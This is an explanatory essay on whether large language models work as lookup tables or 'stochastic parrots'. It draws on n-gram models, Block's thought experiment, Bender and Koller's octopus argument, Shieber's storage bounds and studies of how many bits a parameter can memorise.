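# Are language models lookup tables or stochastic parrots? What the evidence shows and whether it can settle the question

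## What is a language model, and what would make it a lookup table?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and works out what is likely to come next. Companies build chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini around these models, which now write software, translate between languages and prove theorems. People disagree about how the models do this. One family of explanations is that a model succeeds because the answer, or something very like it, was already in the text it learned from. In the most literal version, the model is a lookup table, a store that pairs each possible input with a ready-made output and computes nothing else. In looser versions, the model stitches familiar phrases together, which is roughly what people mean by "stochastic parrot", a label that Emily Bender and colleagues gave these models in 2021. These versions lead to different predictions,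 so a result that refutes one may not refute another.

### Predicting the next token

The textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as one that assigns a probability to each possible next word. After "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", the words "blue" and "clear" should get a good share of the probability and "refrigerator" almost none. In practice, models predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words; GPT-4 splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". A chatbot writes every answer by picking a token according to the probabilities, adding it to the text, and running the model again on the longer text.

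The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, describe how training sets them. The parameters start out random, so the model's first guesses are no better than chance. The training program gives the model a passage from its training corpus, such as "The cat is on the", compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next in the text, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over billions of steps. Training treats a correct guess the same whether the model recalled it or calculated it, and most of the dispute arises from this.

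This first stage, pretraining, produces a model that continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers then train it further on requests paired with good responses, and on people's rankings of alternative responses. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, stresses that this later training changes the same parameters that hold the model's knowledge and skills, rather than adding a removable filter on top of them.

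Another kind of later training uses problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming. The model writes out attempts at a problem and a program checks them. In the simplest scheme, which *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) sets out, a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0. Training then makes the rewarded kind of attempt more probable. The model learns from its own attempts, so people don't need to write the solutions. *Where and What to Reward* (2026) compares four training runs from one base model, two with rewards of this kind and two with rewards of another kind. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 71.6% to between 77.6% and 81.0% across the four, so checkable answers were not the only basis for rewards that helped. The share of answers with reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to around 20%, and correct answers in the wrong format had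 been rare to begin with, so tidier formatting does not explain the gain. These results leave open whether the training built a new ability or made the model favor solutions it could already produce. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, the scientists behind the International AI Safety Report see improvements coming increasingly from work done after pretraining.

After training, a model's parameters stay fixed unless it is trained further; a user's prompt does not change them (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). The model therefore answers a new question using only its parameters and the text it is given. Many products add a search engine or a file store, and those products do retrieve information in the ordinary sense. The argument is about what the model does without these tools.

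### A model that really is a table

One kind of language model does consist of a table, and it makes a useful standard of comparison. An n-gram model predicts the next token from counts of what followed the last few tokens in its corpus. The simplest useful version, the bigram model, looks back one word. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate it with a corpus of three sentences:

- I am Sam
- Sam I am
- I do not like green eggs and ham

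Training consists of counting which word follows which. The whole model fits in a few lines:

| After this | the corpus has |
|---|---|
| start of sentence | I (2), Sam (1) |
| I | am (2), do (1) |
| am | Sam (1), end of sentence (1) |
| Sam | I (1), end of sentence (1) |
| do | not (1) |
| not | like (1) |
| like | green (1) |
| green | eggs (1) |
| eggs | and (1) |
| and | ham (1) |
| ham | end of sentence (1) |

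Dividing each count by its row total gives the probability that one word follows another. "I" occurs three times and "am" follows it twice, so the probability of "am" after "I" is 2/3. Multiplying these probabilities for each successive word gives the probability of a whole sentence.

Even this toy model can produce a new sentence. "Sam I do not like green eggs and ham" isn't in the corpus, but every pair of adjacent words in it is, and the model gives it a probability of 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/3, or 1/18. A novel sentence is therefore weak evidence against the parrot picture.

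The sentence "I like ham" gets a probability of zero because "like" never follows "I" in the corpus, although all three words appear there. A table that uses the previous two words cannot predict anything after "I like", because that pair never occurs and there is nothing to count. The usual fix, smoothing, gives a little probability to pairs that never occurred. Adding one to every count gives both "like" and "eggs" a probability of 1/14 after "I". The table cannot rank "I like" above "I eggs" because it doesn't record that "like" is the sort of word that follows "I".

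Using more of the preceding words to predict the next one makes a model's output more fluent and also more like copying. Jurafsky and Martin trained a model on Shakespeare's works to predict each word from the previous three. One of its sentences, "It cannot be but so", comes straight from *King John*. "It cannot be" has only six continuations in Shakespeare's works, so there were few alternatives to copying him.

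### What a neural network does with an unseen sentence

In *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model*, Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues (2003) set out to fix the inability of n-gram tables to generalize between similar sentences that share hardly any words. For example, if the corpus contains "The cat is walking in the bedroom", a good model should also assign a fairly high probability to "A dog was running in a room".

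Their network does it in two steps. First it replaces each word with a list of numbers, 30 to 100 of them in their experiments, which training adjusts along with the network's other parameters. Words that play similar roles, such as "cat" and "dog", tend to get similar lists. Then it feeds the lists for the preceding words through a formula that gives a probability for every word in the vocabulary. The formula is smooth, meaning that a small change in the lists changes the probabilities only slightly. Training on one sentence about a cat in a bedroom therefore raises the probability of many sentences about dogs, rooms and running. The network beat the best n-gram models of its day on two text corpora.

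This design contains a lookup table that turns each word into its list of numbers. The table has one entry per word and no entries for sentences. The rest is calculation, which works on any sequence of words. Current models keep this outline and add a great deal in the middle. Nearly all of them are transformers, in which each token's numbers change from layer to layer according to the tokens around it, so that "it" can take on information from the noun it refers to.

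Linguists have long known the limits of n-gram models, and some of them assume that everything else that learns from strings of words has the same limits. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, call this the String Statistics Strawman. They argue that training on strings doesn't limit a model to representing only strings, since children too learn language from a stream of sound. They seem right about this. But a network will produce some prediction for any input, and that alone doesn't show that the prediction is good or that it rests on anything deeper than resemblance to sentences in the corpus. Bengio and colleagues designed their network to use this resemblance.

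### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine meant to show that it matters how a system produces its answers, even if the answers are good enough.

Block was arguing against the idea behind the Turing test, in which a judge types questions to a hidden machine and a hidden person and tries to tell which is which. In the version he attacks, being intelligent is simply being able to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. Block asks the reader to imagine every conversation that people could type in an hour, an enormous but finite number. A large and clever team goes through them and records on tape those in which one party's replies are all sensible, perhaps in the style of Block's Aunt Bertha. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next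 line. After the person's second sentence, it searches for conversations that begin with all three lines so far, and it continues this way for the hour.

Such a machine would reply sensibly to anything, but Block writes that it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of it. Block compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. He plays brilliantly, but the grandmasters came up with all the moves. So being able to reply sensibly is not enough for intelligence, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the internal process that produces it.

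Two objections to Block's argument bear on language models. The first is that nobody could build his machine, which by his own rough estimate would need 10^1500 recorded conversations. Block replies that he is refuting a definition of intelligence, so the machine only has to be conceivable. The second objection is that he tacitly requires intelligent things to work the way humans do. He denies this, because he accepts that Martians with a quite different psychology could be intelligent and rules out only one way of producing replies.

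Block's argument shows that test scores alone cannot settle whether a chatbot works like his machine, but it gives no reason to think that any actual chatbot does. His table is complete, so it would pass every test that fits within the hour, including trick questions and problems invented that morning. A training corpus holds only what people happened to write, so anyone who explains a real model by retrieval is describing an incomplete table, which would have to fail some of those tests.

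### Five retrieval explanations, from strongest to weakest

Where the model should fail depends on which explanation is being tested. The table below lists five, starting with the one that rules out the most and is therefore the easiest to refute, and applies each to the same problem, 47 + 38. The competing account is that the model has a general procedure, here the school method of adding column by column and carrying. *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) defines a rule as a generalisation with variables that any instance of the right type can fill. Carrying fits this definition because it works for any digits.

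| Explanation | How the model would answer 47 + 38 | What would point to a general procedure instead |
|---|---|---|
| Stored answers | It has "47 + 38 = 85" on file. | Right answers to sums that are not in the corpus |
| N-gram statistics | It gives whatever most often followed "38 =". | Answers that change correctly when only the first number changes |
| Nearest match | It finds "47 + 37 = 84" and answers 84, or something close. | Right answers where the most similar stored sum would mislead |
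| Shallow heuristics | It adds each column and ignores the carry, which gives 75. | Right answers where the shortcut and the true method disagree |
| Interpolation | It gets 85, having seen many two-digit sums. | Right answers for numbers far longer than any in training |

A shallow heuristic can look like competence because it gives the right answer on many inputs. Adding without carrying works for 41 + 38. A model that makes the verb agree with the closest noun will usually be right, but it will choose "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". The fourth explanation usually posits a collection of such shortcuts, which is much harder to detect than any single one because each shortcut handles cases that others get wrong.

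Interpolation is the most defensible of the five, but also the hardest to pin down. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) define it as success on cases sufficiently similar to the training examples "under an appropriate notion of similarity". Whether the claim can be tested depends on how similarity is measured. If it is measured by number of digits, the claim is precise and a single experiment could refute it. If nobody specifies the measure before seeing the results, any success can count as close to something in the corpus.

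The right explanation can differ from task to task. One model may well recite a famous poem from storage, guess at a sum using a shortcut, and follow a real procedure to sort a list. Errors are not always evidence against a procedure, since people who know how to carry still get long sums wrong.

### "It only predicts the next token"

Millière and Buckner reject the popular argument that a language model cannot be reasoning because it was trained to predict the next token and therefore does nothing else. They call this the redescription fallacy and find two mistakes in it. The argument leaves out the later training, which optimises the model for other things. It also assumes that the objective that shaped a system fully describes what the system does.

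The first correction matters less than it seems to, because even after all the later training the model still outputs one token at a time, and a critic can fairly say so. The second correction is the important one. A model that has stored the answer to "47 + 38 =" will give "85" a high probability, and so will a model that works it out by carrying the one. Both are predicting the next token, so that description can't help anyone choose between them. Millière and Buckner's 2024 paper makes a similar point about a piano, which is a set of hammers striking strings, but it does not follow that it cannot produce harmony. To make the argument work, a critic would have to show that no token predictor could carry out the process in question.

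Some replies to the slogan miss this too. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) points out that for their users the models are also joke tellers and sources of advice. This is true, but it doesn't rule out a lookup table, since Aunt Bertha's tape could also tell jokes.

*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) offers a better argument. It proposes that the task a system was trained for leaves marks on it, much as human bodies still show the strain of a shift from four legs to two. It conjectures that next-word prediction shapes a model's basic nature more than instruction tuning does. That is a reason to look for particular kinds of error, but it is compatible with any of the five explanations and with a general procedure. The paper also appeared before training on checkable problems became as important as it is now, so experiments on current models would have to test how far the conjecture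 holds for them.

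## What does it mean to call a model a stochastic parrot, and can that be tested?

The argument behind the phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), in which Bender and Koller (2020) argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means, and that a good enough test would reveal this. The claim about testing makes their argument bolder than Ned Block's thought experiment, in which a machine replies sensibly for an hour without any intelligence and its behaviour never reveals the lack. The phrase first appeared in 2021, in a paper Bender wrote with other colleagues, and people have since attached it to at least seven different claims. An experiment could refute some of them, but no performance by a model could refute the constitutive ones, which concern what a word such as "understanding" requires.

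### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller define form as whatever one can observe of language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. They define meaning as a relation between form and something outside language. They write meaning as a set of pairs, M ⊆ E × I, where E contains the expressions of a language and I contains communicative intents, which are what people use those expressions to convey. A pair (e, i) belongs to M if someone can use e to evoke i, and they define understanding as the process of getting from e to i.

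An expression also has a conventional meaning, which stays the same from one use to the next. Listeners combine it with guesses about the speaker's situation and state of mind. If a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", that person has to work out that this means tucking a hand inside the coat. Conventional meaning also involves things outside language, because there has to be some way to check a sentence against the world.

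The argument then goes like this:

1. The training corpus of a language model contains only form.
2. Conventional meanings and communicative intents both connect form to things that are not form.
3. Form alone carries too little information for a learner to recover those connections.
4. So a model trained only on form cannot learn meaning, however much text it gets.

To illustrate this, they imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands, who talk by telegraph over an undersea cable. An octopus called O taps the cable. O knows no English but is excellent at spotting patterns, and it eventually learns to predict B's replies very accurately. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself.

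Small talk goes well. Next, A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks. O has noticed that "coconut" and "rope" turn up in the same places as "mango" and "nail", so it sends what B usually sent on such occasions: "Cool idea, great job!" A may well be satisfied, but only because she supplies all the meaning. Finally a bear chases A, who has a few sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon. O has never met a stick or a bear, and here, Bender and Koller think, it would fail. (They tried the same plea on GPT-2, a model from 2019, and got nonsense.)

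Two further examples do not involve reasoning about bears. In one, a model trains on all the Java code on GitHub, without a compiler or any program's inputs and outputs, and then has to execute a program. In the other, a model trains on English text and a large set of photographs, with nothing to connect the two, and then has to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller readily admit that these tests are unfair, and their point is that they are unfair because the training data leave out what the model is tested on.

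Bender and Koller argue that O couldn't keep up the pretence however long it listened, because people keep coming up with new things to say and O would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of stimulus and response. This is the weakest step in the argument. There are also infinitely many addition problems, yet a child who can carry needs to memorise only the sums of single digits. O needs an infinite memory only if all it can do is store pairs. Bender and Koller could fairly reply that nobody knows of a procedure for conversation as compact as the one for addition, but then they would be claiming only that O is unlikely to find one, which is much weaker than proving that it couldn't.

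They also appeal to how children learn. Dutch-speaking children who choose to watch German television don't pick up German from it, and infants learned to tell Mandarin sounds apart when they heard a live speaker but not when they watched a recording on a screen. This is a good answer to Futrell and Mahowald's point that children too learn from a stream of sound, because that sound comes with a person who is looking at the same things. But evidence about what children need doesn't show what every learner needs, and a language model takes in far more words than any child hears.

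### One sentence from 2021

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) is mainly about harms: the energy that large models use, the prejudices in web text, and readers who mistake fluent output for the words of someone accountable. It defines the term in a single sentence, which describes a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms it has observed", guided by "probabilistic information about how they combine" and "without any reference to meaning".

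The claim that a model stitches text together describes a mechanism, which researchers can look for. The claim that it does so without reference to meaning comes from the octopus argument, which "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" cites. The paper also argues that a model's text is not grounded in communicative intent or in any model of the world or the reader's state of mind, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener.

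Salvaggio (2026), in a line-by-line reading of the passage, notes that it is easy to rebut because much of the web consists of people sharing thoughts with each other. He defends it by arguing that the text preserves the surface of those exchanges but loses the intent. He also takes the remark about a model of the world to be about what the text is based on, and he allows that a network may contain a model of its own closed world of language. On that reading, finding a working model of some domain inside a network would not refute the sentence, but researchers also cannot use the claim to predict what they will find there.

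A footnote in the 2021 paper proposes testing for communicative intent by asking whether the system, or the organisation that deploys it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces. Taken literally, this means a legislature could give a chatbot communicative intent by passing a liability law, without any change to the model's parameters. That presumably wasn't the intended meaning, but it shows how much of the paper's concern was with responsibility. Salvaggio summarises "stochastic parrot" as fluent text without informed intention or accountability.

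### "Just a description"

*Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025) includes a long interview in which Bender's colleagues ask her what she meant by the phrase. She now prefers the verb "to parrot", meaning to repeat without understanding, because she thinks actual parrots surely have some kind of inner life. Some people hear the phrase as an insult. Bender says it is insulting when applied to a person, but "just a description" when applied to a language model, which she says has no inner life.

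"Stochastic parrot" is a description, but it may still be testable, since descriptions can be wrong. Opening a box, for example, tests the claim that it is empty. Whether the claim that a model is a stochastic parrot can be tested depends on which part of the description is in question. There is no agreed way to look for an inner life, but it is possible to test whether a model is stitching pieces of text together.

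Costello raised the obvious objection to stitching, that the models produce new text all the time. Bender answered that "stochastic" covers this, because the model repeats things back according to a probability distribution, "but not verbatim". This answers the claim that novelty alone refutes the parrot description, since even the toy bigram model could remix its three sentences into a new one.

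But the reply leaves the size of the remixed pieces unspecified. If they are five-word phrases, one can search the corpus for them and check whether the model fails where no suitable phrases exist. If single words count as pieces, any text is a remix, including *King Lear*, and no output could count against the claim.

Bender has also made a claim that sounds much easier to test. The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'* reports a lecture in which she said that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared the model to a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that answers any question with a random stock phrase. If this means that models are right about as often as random guesses would be, it is false. The base model in the previous section solved most of the MATH500 problems before the reward training began, which random guessing would not do. She probably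 means that the model picks a likely next word whether or not the result is true. That is a respectable position, but unlike the comparison with the toy, it gives no reason to expect a low score.

### Two attempts to sort the readings

*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* (2026) separates seven claims that people make with the phrase. It judges two of them refuted: that a model is a Markov chain, in effect a large n-gram model, and that it cannot revise its beliefs. It considers three others weakened: that a model's competence is brittle, that its internal process is the wrong kind for reasoning, and that it has no goals. It considers the remaining two impossible to refute: that a model is not accountable and that it lacks some ingredient beyond computation. The essay objects that people with quite different views can all agree with "stochastic parrot", and that a critic who loses on one version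 can move to another without admitting it.

Some of that movement is an illusion, because different people hold the different versions. The 2021 paper's co-authors now hold different views, as the essay itself notes, and none of them should have to answer for another's later opinions. Bender still calls the models souped-up autocomplete, while Margaret Mitchell has co-written a warning about autonomous agents that credits them with abilities well beyond parroting.

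The list has other faults as an account of what sceptics think. It omits grounding, the connection between words and things, even though the octopus argument is about grounding, and Bender and Koller appear only in a footnote. It also suggests that a sceptic who demands a particular internal process may be making the same claim as someone who demands a soul. Block is a counterexample, because he cared about the internal process but asked for nothing that a machine couldn't have.

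A transformer that reads at most 1,000 tokens at a time meets the textbook definition of a Markov chain, because its next prediction depends only on those tokens. But it does not contain a table of how often each token followed each passage. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, such a table would need a row for each of about 10^4700 possible 1,000-token passages.

Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism in the Language of the Theory*, sorts sceptical arguments by the kind of limit they would place on a model's ability to produce language as well as people do:

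- **Computability:** no computer program could do it.
- **Tractability:** a program could, but it would take impossibly long.
- **Learnability:** a fast enough program exists, but a language model couldn't learn it from any realistic amount of data.
- **Capacity:** a language model is too simple a kind of machine to represent it.
- **Category error:** producing language is not a matter of computation in the first place.

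This shows what a sceptic would have to prove. Van Rooij and colleagues, for example, claimed to prove that systems like language models cannot learn human-like intelligence from data. Guerzhoy finds that their proof instead shows that some functions are unlearnable under standard assumptions. It remains an open question whether human language is one of them.

Guerzhoy treats the stochastic parrot as a claim about capacity, by analogy with n-gram models, which cannot add two arbitrary integers however many preceding words they use. The phrase "stitching together sequences" does invite that reading, but *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* explicitly contrasts n-gram models, which typically use five words or fewer, with transformers, which use far longer stretches of text and produce paragraphs that at least seem coherent.

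Bender and Koller's octopus argument also fits Guerzhoy's scheme badly. Guerzhoy splits it into a learnability claim, which enough data might overcome, and a category error. But Bender and Koller allow that a system with the right kind of data could learn meaning, so they can hardly think language lies outside computation. Their claim is about learnability, but it is stronger than the version on Guerzhoy's list, because they say outright that no amount of text would be enough. Guerzhoy does concede that translating informal arguments into formal ones loses nuance, and notes that Bender and Koller leave room for models with grounding.

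The table below takes the seven readings from *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, adds grounding, and sets out what each would lead one to expect.

| Reading | What it asserts | What it predicts | What would count against it | Constitutive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-gram | The model continues text from counts of token sequences. | It fails where the corpus lacks the sequences it needs. | Right answers that no sequences in the corpus supply | No |
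| Brittle | Its competence consists of surface patterns. | Accuracy collapses on out-of-distribution cases, which differ in kind from the training examples. | Steady accuracy on such cases | No |
| Wrong process | It lacks the operations that make up reasoning. | Nobody will find those operations inside it. | A circuit, meaning a part of the network that interventions show to perform the operation | Only if the sceptic won't name the operation |
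| Frozen | It cannot revise its beliefs after training. | It ignores new evidence in a prompt. | Answers that change correctly with the evidence | Only if nothing but a change of parameters counts as revision |
| Ungrounded | Text alone cannot connect words to things or intents. | A model trained only on text fails when an answer depends on the world. | A text-only model that copes with such cases | Partly: the definition of meaning is, the prediction is not |
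| No goals | It pursues no ends of its own. | It drops an aim when circumstances change. | Persistent pursuit of an aim that nobody gave it | Only if a machine's goals cannot count as its own |
| No accountability | Reasoning requires someone who answers for what they say. | Nothing about performance | A change in the model's social standing, but no test score | Yes |
| Missing ingredient | Thought needs consciousness, a soul or something else beyond computation. | Nothing about performance | Nothing that a model could do | Yes |

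Constitutive claims are legitimate, because people have good reasons to care whether anyone is accountable for a piece of medical advice, even if the advice is right. But it is a mistake to use such a claim to predict what a model will do.

### From a definition to a forecast

Someone might argue that understanding means connecting words to communicative intents, and that a language model doesn't understand because it has never had access to intents. They might then conclude that a language model will never run a business, because running a business requires understanding.

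The argument uses "understanding" in two senses. At the start it means a particular relation between words and intents, and by the end it means whatever it takes to run a business. The conclusion follows only with an auxiliary assumption, one that connects a hypothesis to a prediction. Here the assumption is that running a business requires the defined relation. If a model then runs a business well, the reasoner can give up that assumption and keep the definition. The claim that the model doesn't understand is then not refuted, but it doesn't by itself imply anything about whether the model can run a business.

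Bender and Koller move from a definition to a prediction. They write that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test", because it cannot connect its utterances to the world. They argue for this prediction and don't rely on the definition alone. They say that sensible replies to new situations require reasoning about the world, and the only alternative they consider is an infinite list of memorised pairs. Their mistake is to overlook other alternatives, as addition shows.

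The words "sufficiently sensitive" are a bigger problem because they set no standard in advance. If a model passes, one can always say that the test was not sensitive enough. Bender and Koller's specific examples are better science than this general statement, because we can observe whether a model succeeds or fails at them. Their claim that no pure language model could complete "Three plus five equals" was the most open to being proved wrong.

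Researchers had begun to build translation systems from text in two languages without any paired translations. Bender and Koller admit that if such systems became as accurate as ordinary ones, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they add that it might instead show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding, which would leave their conclusion intact. If they choose between these interpretations only after seeing the result, they haven't made a prediction about translation.

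They also use performance as evidence when it supports their view. They reject the idea that a network's internal representations amount to meaning, partly because those representations are not enough to build a coconut catapult correctly. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* likewise states that no real language understanding is taking place, and cites experiments in which models' scores fell after researchers removed misleading cues from a test. If failing a careful test is evidence against understanding, passing one must be at least some evidence for it.

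Bender and Inie (2026) argue in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* that even flawless performance of a task associated with intelligence would not make a system intelligent. This is a constitutive claim, and Block would agree that good answers are not sufficient for intelligence. They also warn that describing AI in human terms oversells systems that are likely to disappoint. That may be true, but it needs evidence about the systems. If a system could perform flawlessly without being intelligent in their sense, its lack of intelligence is no reason to expect it to perform badly.

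### Text, pictures and rewards

People have disputed whether meaning can come from form alone since at least 2018, when a blog post and a response to it set off a long discussion on Twitter, according to *To Dissect an Octopus*. The most damaging objection is that the corpus in the Java example does pair programs with their behaviour, in plain text. Programmers upload unit tests to GitHub along with their programs, and these short pieces of code state what a program should return for a given input.

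Bender and Koller accept this, but reply that a learner could use the tests only if its developer had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. This seems wrong. A model in training reduces its error whenever it predicts the expected value in a test, even if nobody has marked which lines are tests, and one way to predict that value is to work out what the program does. English text has similar pairs, such as sums followed by answers, questions followed by replies, and recipes followed by comments on how they turned out. A model might still rely on shortcuts, and we need experiments to find out which it learns, because the definition of form cannot settle it.

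The octopus argument still has some force. A model that has read everything ever written about coconuts but has no camera cannot pick one out on a beach. If that ability is part of knowing what "coconut" means, a text-only model lacks part of the meaning. But it may know which coconuts float, how hard they are and what effect one would have on a bear, which is what A needed to know.

By their own account, Bender and Koller's argument doesn't cover models trained on captioned images. They say that a learner could acquire meaning from data that go beyond form, to the extent that those data represent what people intend. Bender is still wary of such models. In the 2025 interview she says that people will overestimate whatever connection a model really has between text and image, because they do so much of the interpreting themselves. Her concern is a good reason to test the connection carefully,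 and she allows that one may exist.

Later training raises a similar difficulty. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) objects that the phrase described models that had only learned to predict internet text, and that today's models are nothing like them. Today's models do still produce one token at a time from parameters that pretraining mostly shaped. But they are also trained on people's ratings of answers, which carry information about what readers want. Salvaggio, who is sympathetic to the 2021 paper, therefore finds its denial of any model of the reader's state of mind the hardest part to accept, because a whole industry now adjusts the text to an imagined reader. He is less impressed by models' ability to look up live information. He argues that a railway timetable reaches the model as more text, and the model responds to it as it would to any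 other prompt.

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* answers the point about ratings by arguing that steering a model towards certain styles or topics doesn't give it communicative intent. In El País' *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (2026), Bender likewise maintains that language models manipulate only form. This is hard to settle for English, because a rating records that someone liked one answer better than another, which reveals little about what that person had in mind.

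Bender and Koller define the meaning of a Java program as the function from its inputs to its outputs, and their imagined model fails to learn it because it never sees a program run. Developers now train models by running the code the models write and rewarding attempts that pass tests. This training supplies the kind of information that the imagined model lacked, so the example gives no reason to think that these models cannot learn what a program means.

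## How much can a model store, and how much does it copy?

A lookup table needs an entry for every input, and language has far too many possible inputs to store. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^20, or about 10^94, different sequences of 20 tokens, about the length of a sentence. That is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is roughly 10^80.

Most of those sequences are gibberish, though, and a practical table would omit them. A fairer count uses Claude Shannon's 1951 estimate that English carries about one bit of information per character, or five per word. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so each additional bit doubles the number of possibilities. Twenty tokens make about 15 words, or 75 bits, so there are roughly 2^75 (4 × 10^22) plausible passages of that length. For passages twice as long, that number is squared.

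### A conversation of less than a minute

Ned Block's imaginary machine, which has a recorded reply to everything a person could type in an hour, would need a table of this kind. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, worked out how long it could keep going if it had the whole universe for storage:

1. Nobody could store a bit in a region smaller than about 10^-35 metres across, because the energy needed would create a black hole. One bit in each such region gives 10^105 bits per cubic metre.
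2. The part of the universe that could have affected any one place since the Big Bang is smaller than 10^79 cubic metres, so it holds fewer than 10^184 bits. Shieber rounds this up to 10^200.
3. The table needs an entry for everything the other person might say, and the number of entries doubles with each bit of what they say. A store of 10^200 bits therefore runs out after log2(10^200) bits, which he puts at about 670.
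4. At one bit per character, 670 bits is about 140 words. People speak some 200 words a minute, so the machine fails within a minute.

The length of the conversation barely depends on the physics, because it grows only with the logarithm of the storage. If Shieber's figure for the universe were too low by a thousand orders of magnitude, the machine would last for 800 words, or about four minutes. Block had suggested that the tapes might fit inside a human head if matter were infinitely divisible somewhere. Shieber replies that, according to current physics, a region's surface area limits the information it can hold, however finely its matter divides. That limit brings the capacity of the universe down to about 10^120 bits.

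In a later paper, *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014), he writes the longest survivable conversation as

t = log2(α r³) / β

where r is the radius of the machine, α reflects how densely it stores bits, and β is the rate at which speech carries information, about 17 bits per second. A machine the size of the universe would last 37 seconds by this formula, but it would need billions of years to fetch a reply from its outer edge. If a signal has to travel from the edge to the centre before the conversation is over, the radius can be at most 27 light-seconds, and the conversation lasts 27 seconds. The size of the universe then drops out of the argument. A machine with a radius of one mile and a terabit in every cubic centimetre would last less than six seconds.

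A cheating machine could do better by storing replies only to the questions it expects. Shieber guards against this by having the judge choose unpredictably. If a machine can handle fewer than half of all possible conversations, the chance that it gets through more than 75 of 100 randomly chosen ones is at most about 1 in 500. The chance that it gets through more than 750 of 1,000 is at most about 1 in 10^27.

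Unlike judges of this kind, millions of chatbot users ask for the same recipes and the same explanation of photosynthesis, so a table of popular questions would keep answering most of them for much longer than 27 seconds. Shieber's bound therefore rules out a complete table but not a partial one. The possible size of a partial table depends on how much a real model can store.

### How many bits fit in a parameter?

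Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much a model can store by training small models on random tokens. Random data contain no patterns, so a model can only get better at predicting them by storing them. Each token came from a vocabulary of 2,048 and so carried 11 bits, which made each 64-token sequence 704 bits.

A model that has stored nothing gives every token a probability of 1/2,048, and someone using its predictions to compress a sequence would still need all 704 bits. A model that has stored the sequence gives each correct token a probability close to 1, and the compressed version needs almost no bits. The difference is what the model holds. For N sequences of S tokens from a vocabulary of size V,

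bits stored = N × S × log2(V) − length of the data when compressed with the model.

As Morris and colleagues enlarged the dataset, the number of bits stored rose until it hit a ceiling. Across models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters, the ceiling was consistently between 3.5 and 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of the parameters from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra precision was not used for storage.

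Other set-ups give lower figures. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed a similar procedure with random labels and got about 0.8 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li, who trained models on invented biographies, found about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training and 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. All of these figures are lower bounds on what a network could hold, because training may not find the best way to pack the data.

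Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (*How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, 2026) argue that earlier experiments underestimated capacity because researchers trained too briefly and tuned too few settings. They trained small transformers on random facts of the form "Paris, capital of, France" and looked for the narrowest network that could learn them all. As the number of facts rose from 45 to 49,920, the width needed grew only logarithmically, so capacity grew exponentially with width.

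That result doesn't support the lookup table view, because every entity in these experiments is a token with its own list of numbers, and the table of these lists grows along with the facts. At the largest size, this table made up 99% of the parameters. With every parameter counted, the figure for the six largest datasets was between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter, and it was levelling off.

Kajitsuka and Sato proved that about √N parameters are enough to store N facts. This doesn't show that an ordinary model could be a lookup table either, because N independent yes-or-no facts contain N bits, so each parameter would have to hold about √N bits. A parameter in an ordinary model has only 16 or 32. A model cannot contain more information than the file it is saved in, so the file's size gives an upper limit on what the model can store, without any experiment.

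### What a trillion parameters can and cannot hold

A model with a trillion parameters, each storing 3.6 bits, holds 3.6 × 10^12 bits. There are 9 × 10^9 ten-digit numbers, so there are 8.1 × 10^19 pairs of them, and the product of each pair takes about 66 bits to store. A table of all the products needs about 5 × 10^21 bits, well over a billion times more than the model holds. Listing each pair in only one order halves the table. Even if all 16 bits of each parameter stored useful information, the full table would still be more than 300 million times too big.

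So if a model reliably multiplies randomly chosen ten-digit numbers without a calculator, it is not reading the answers from a complete table. The same is true of any task with that many equally likely inputs. For such tasks, we can rule out stored answers, one of the five retrieval explanations, without searching the training corpus.

Limits on storage can't show whether a model calculates the answers to small problems or looks them up. All 8,100 products of two two-digit numbers take about 113,000 bits, which would fit in some 32,000 parameters, so a correct answer to 47 × 38 is no evidence that a model can multiply.

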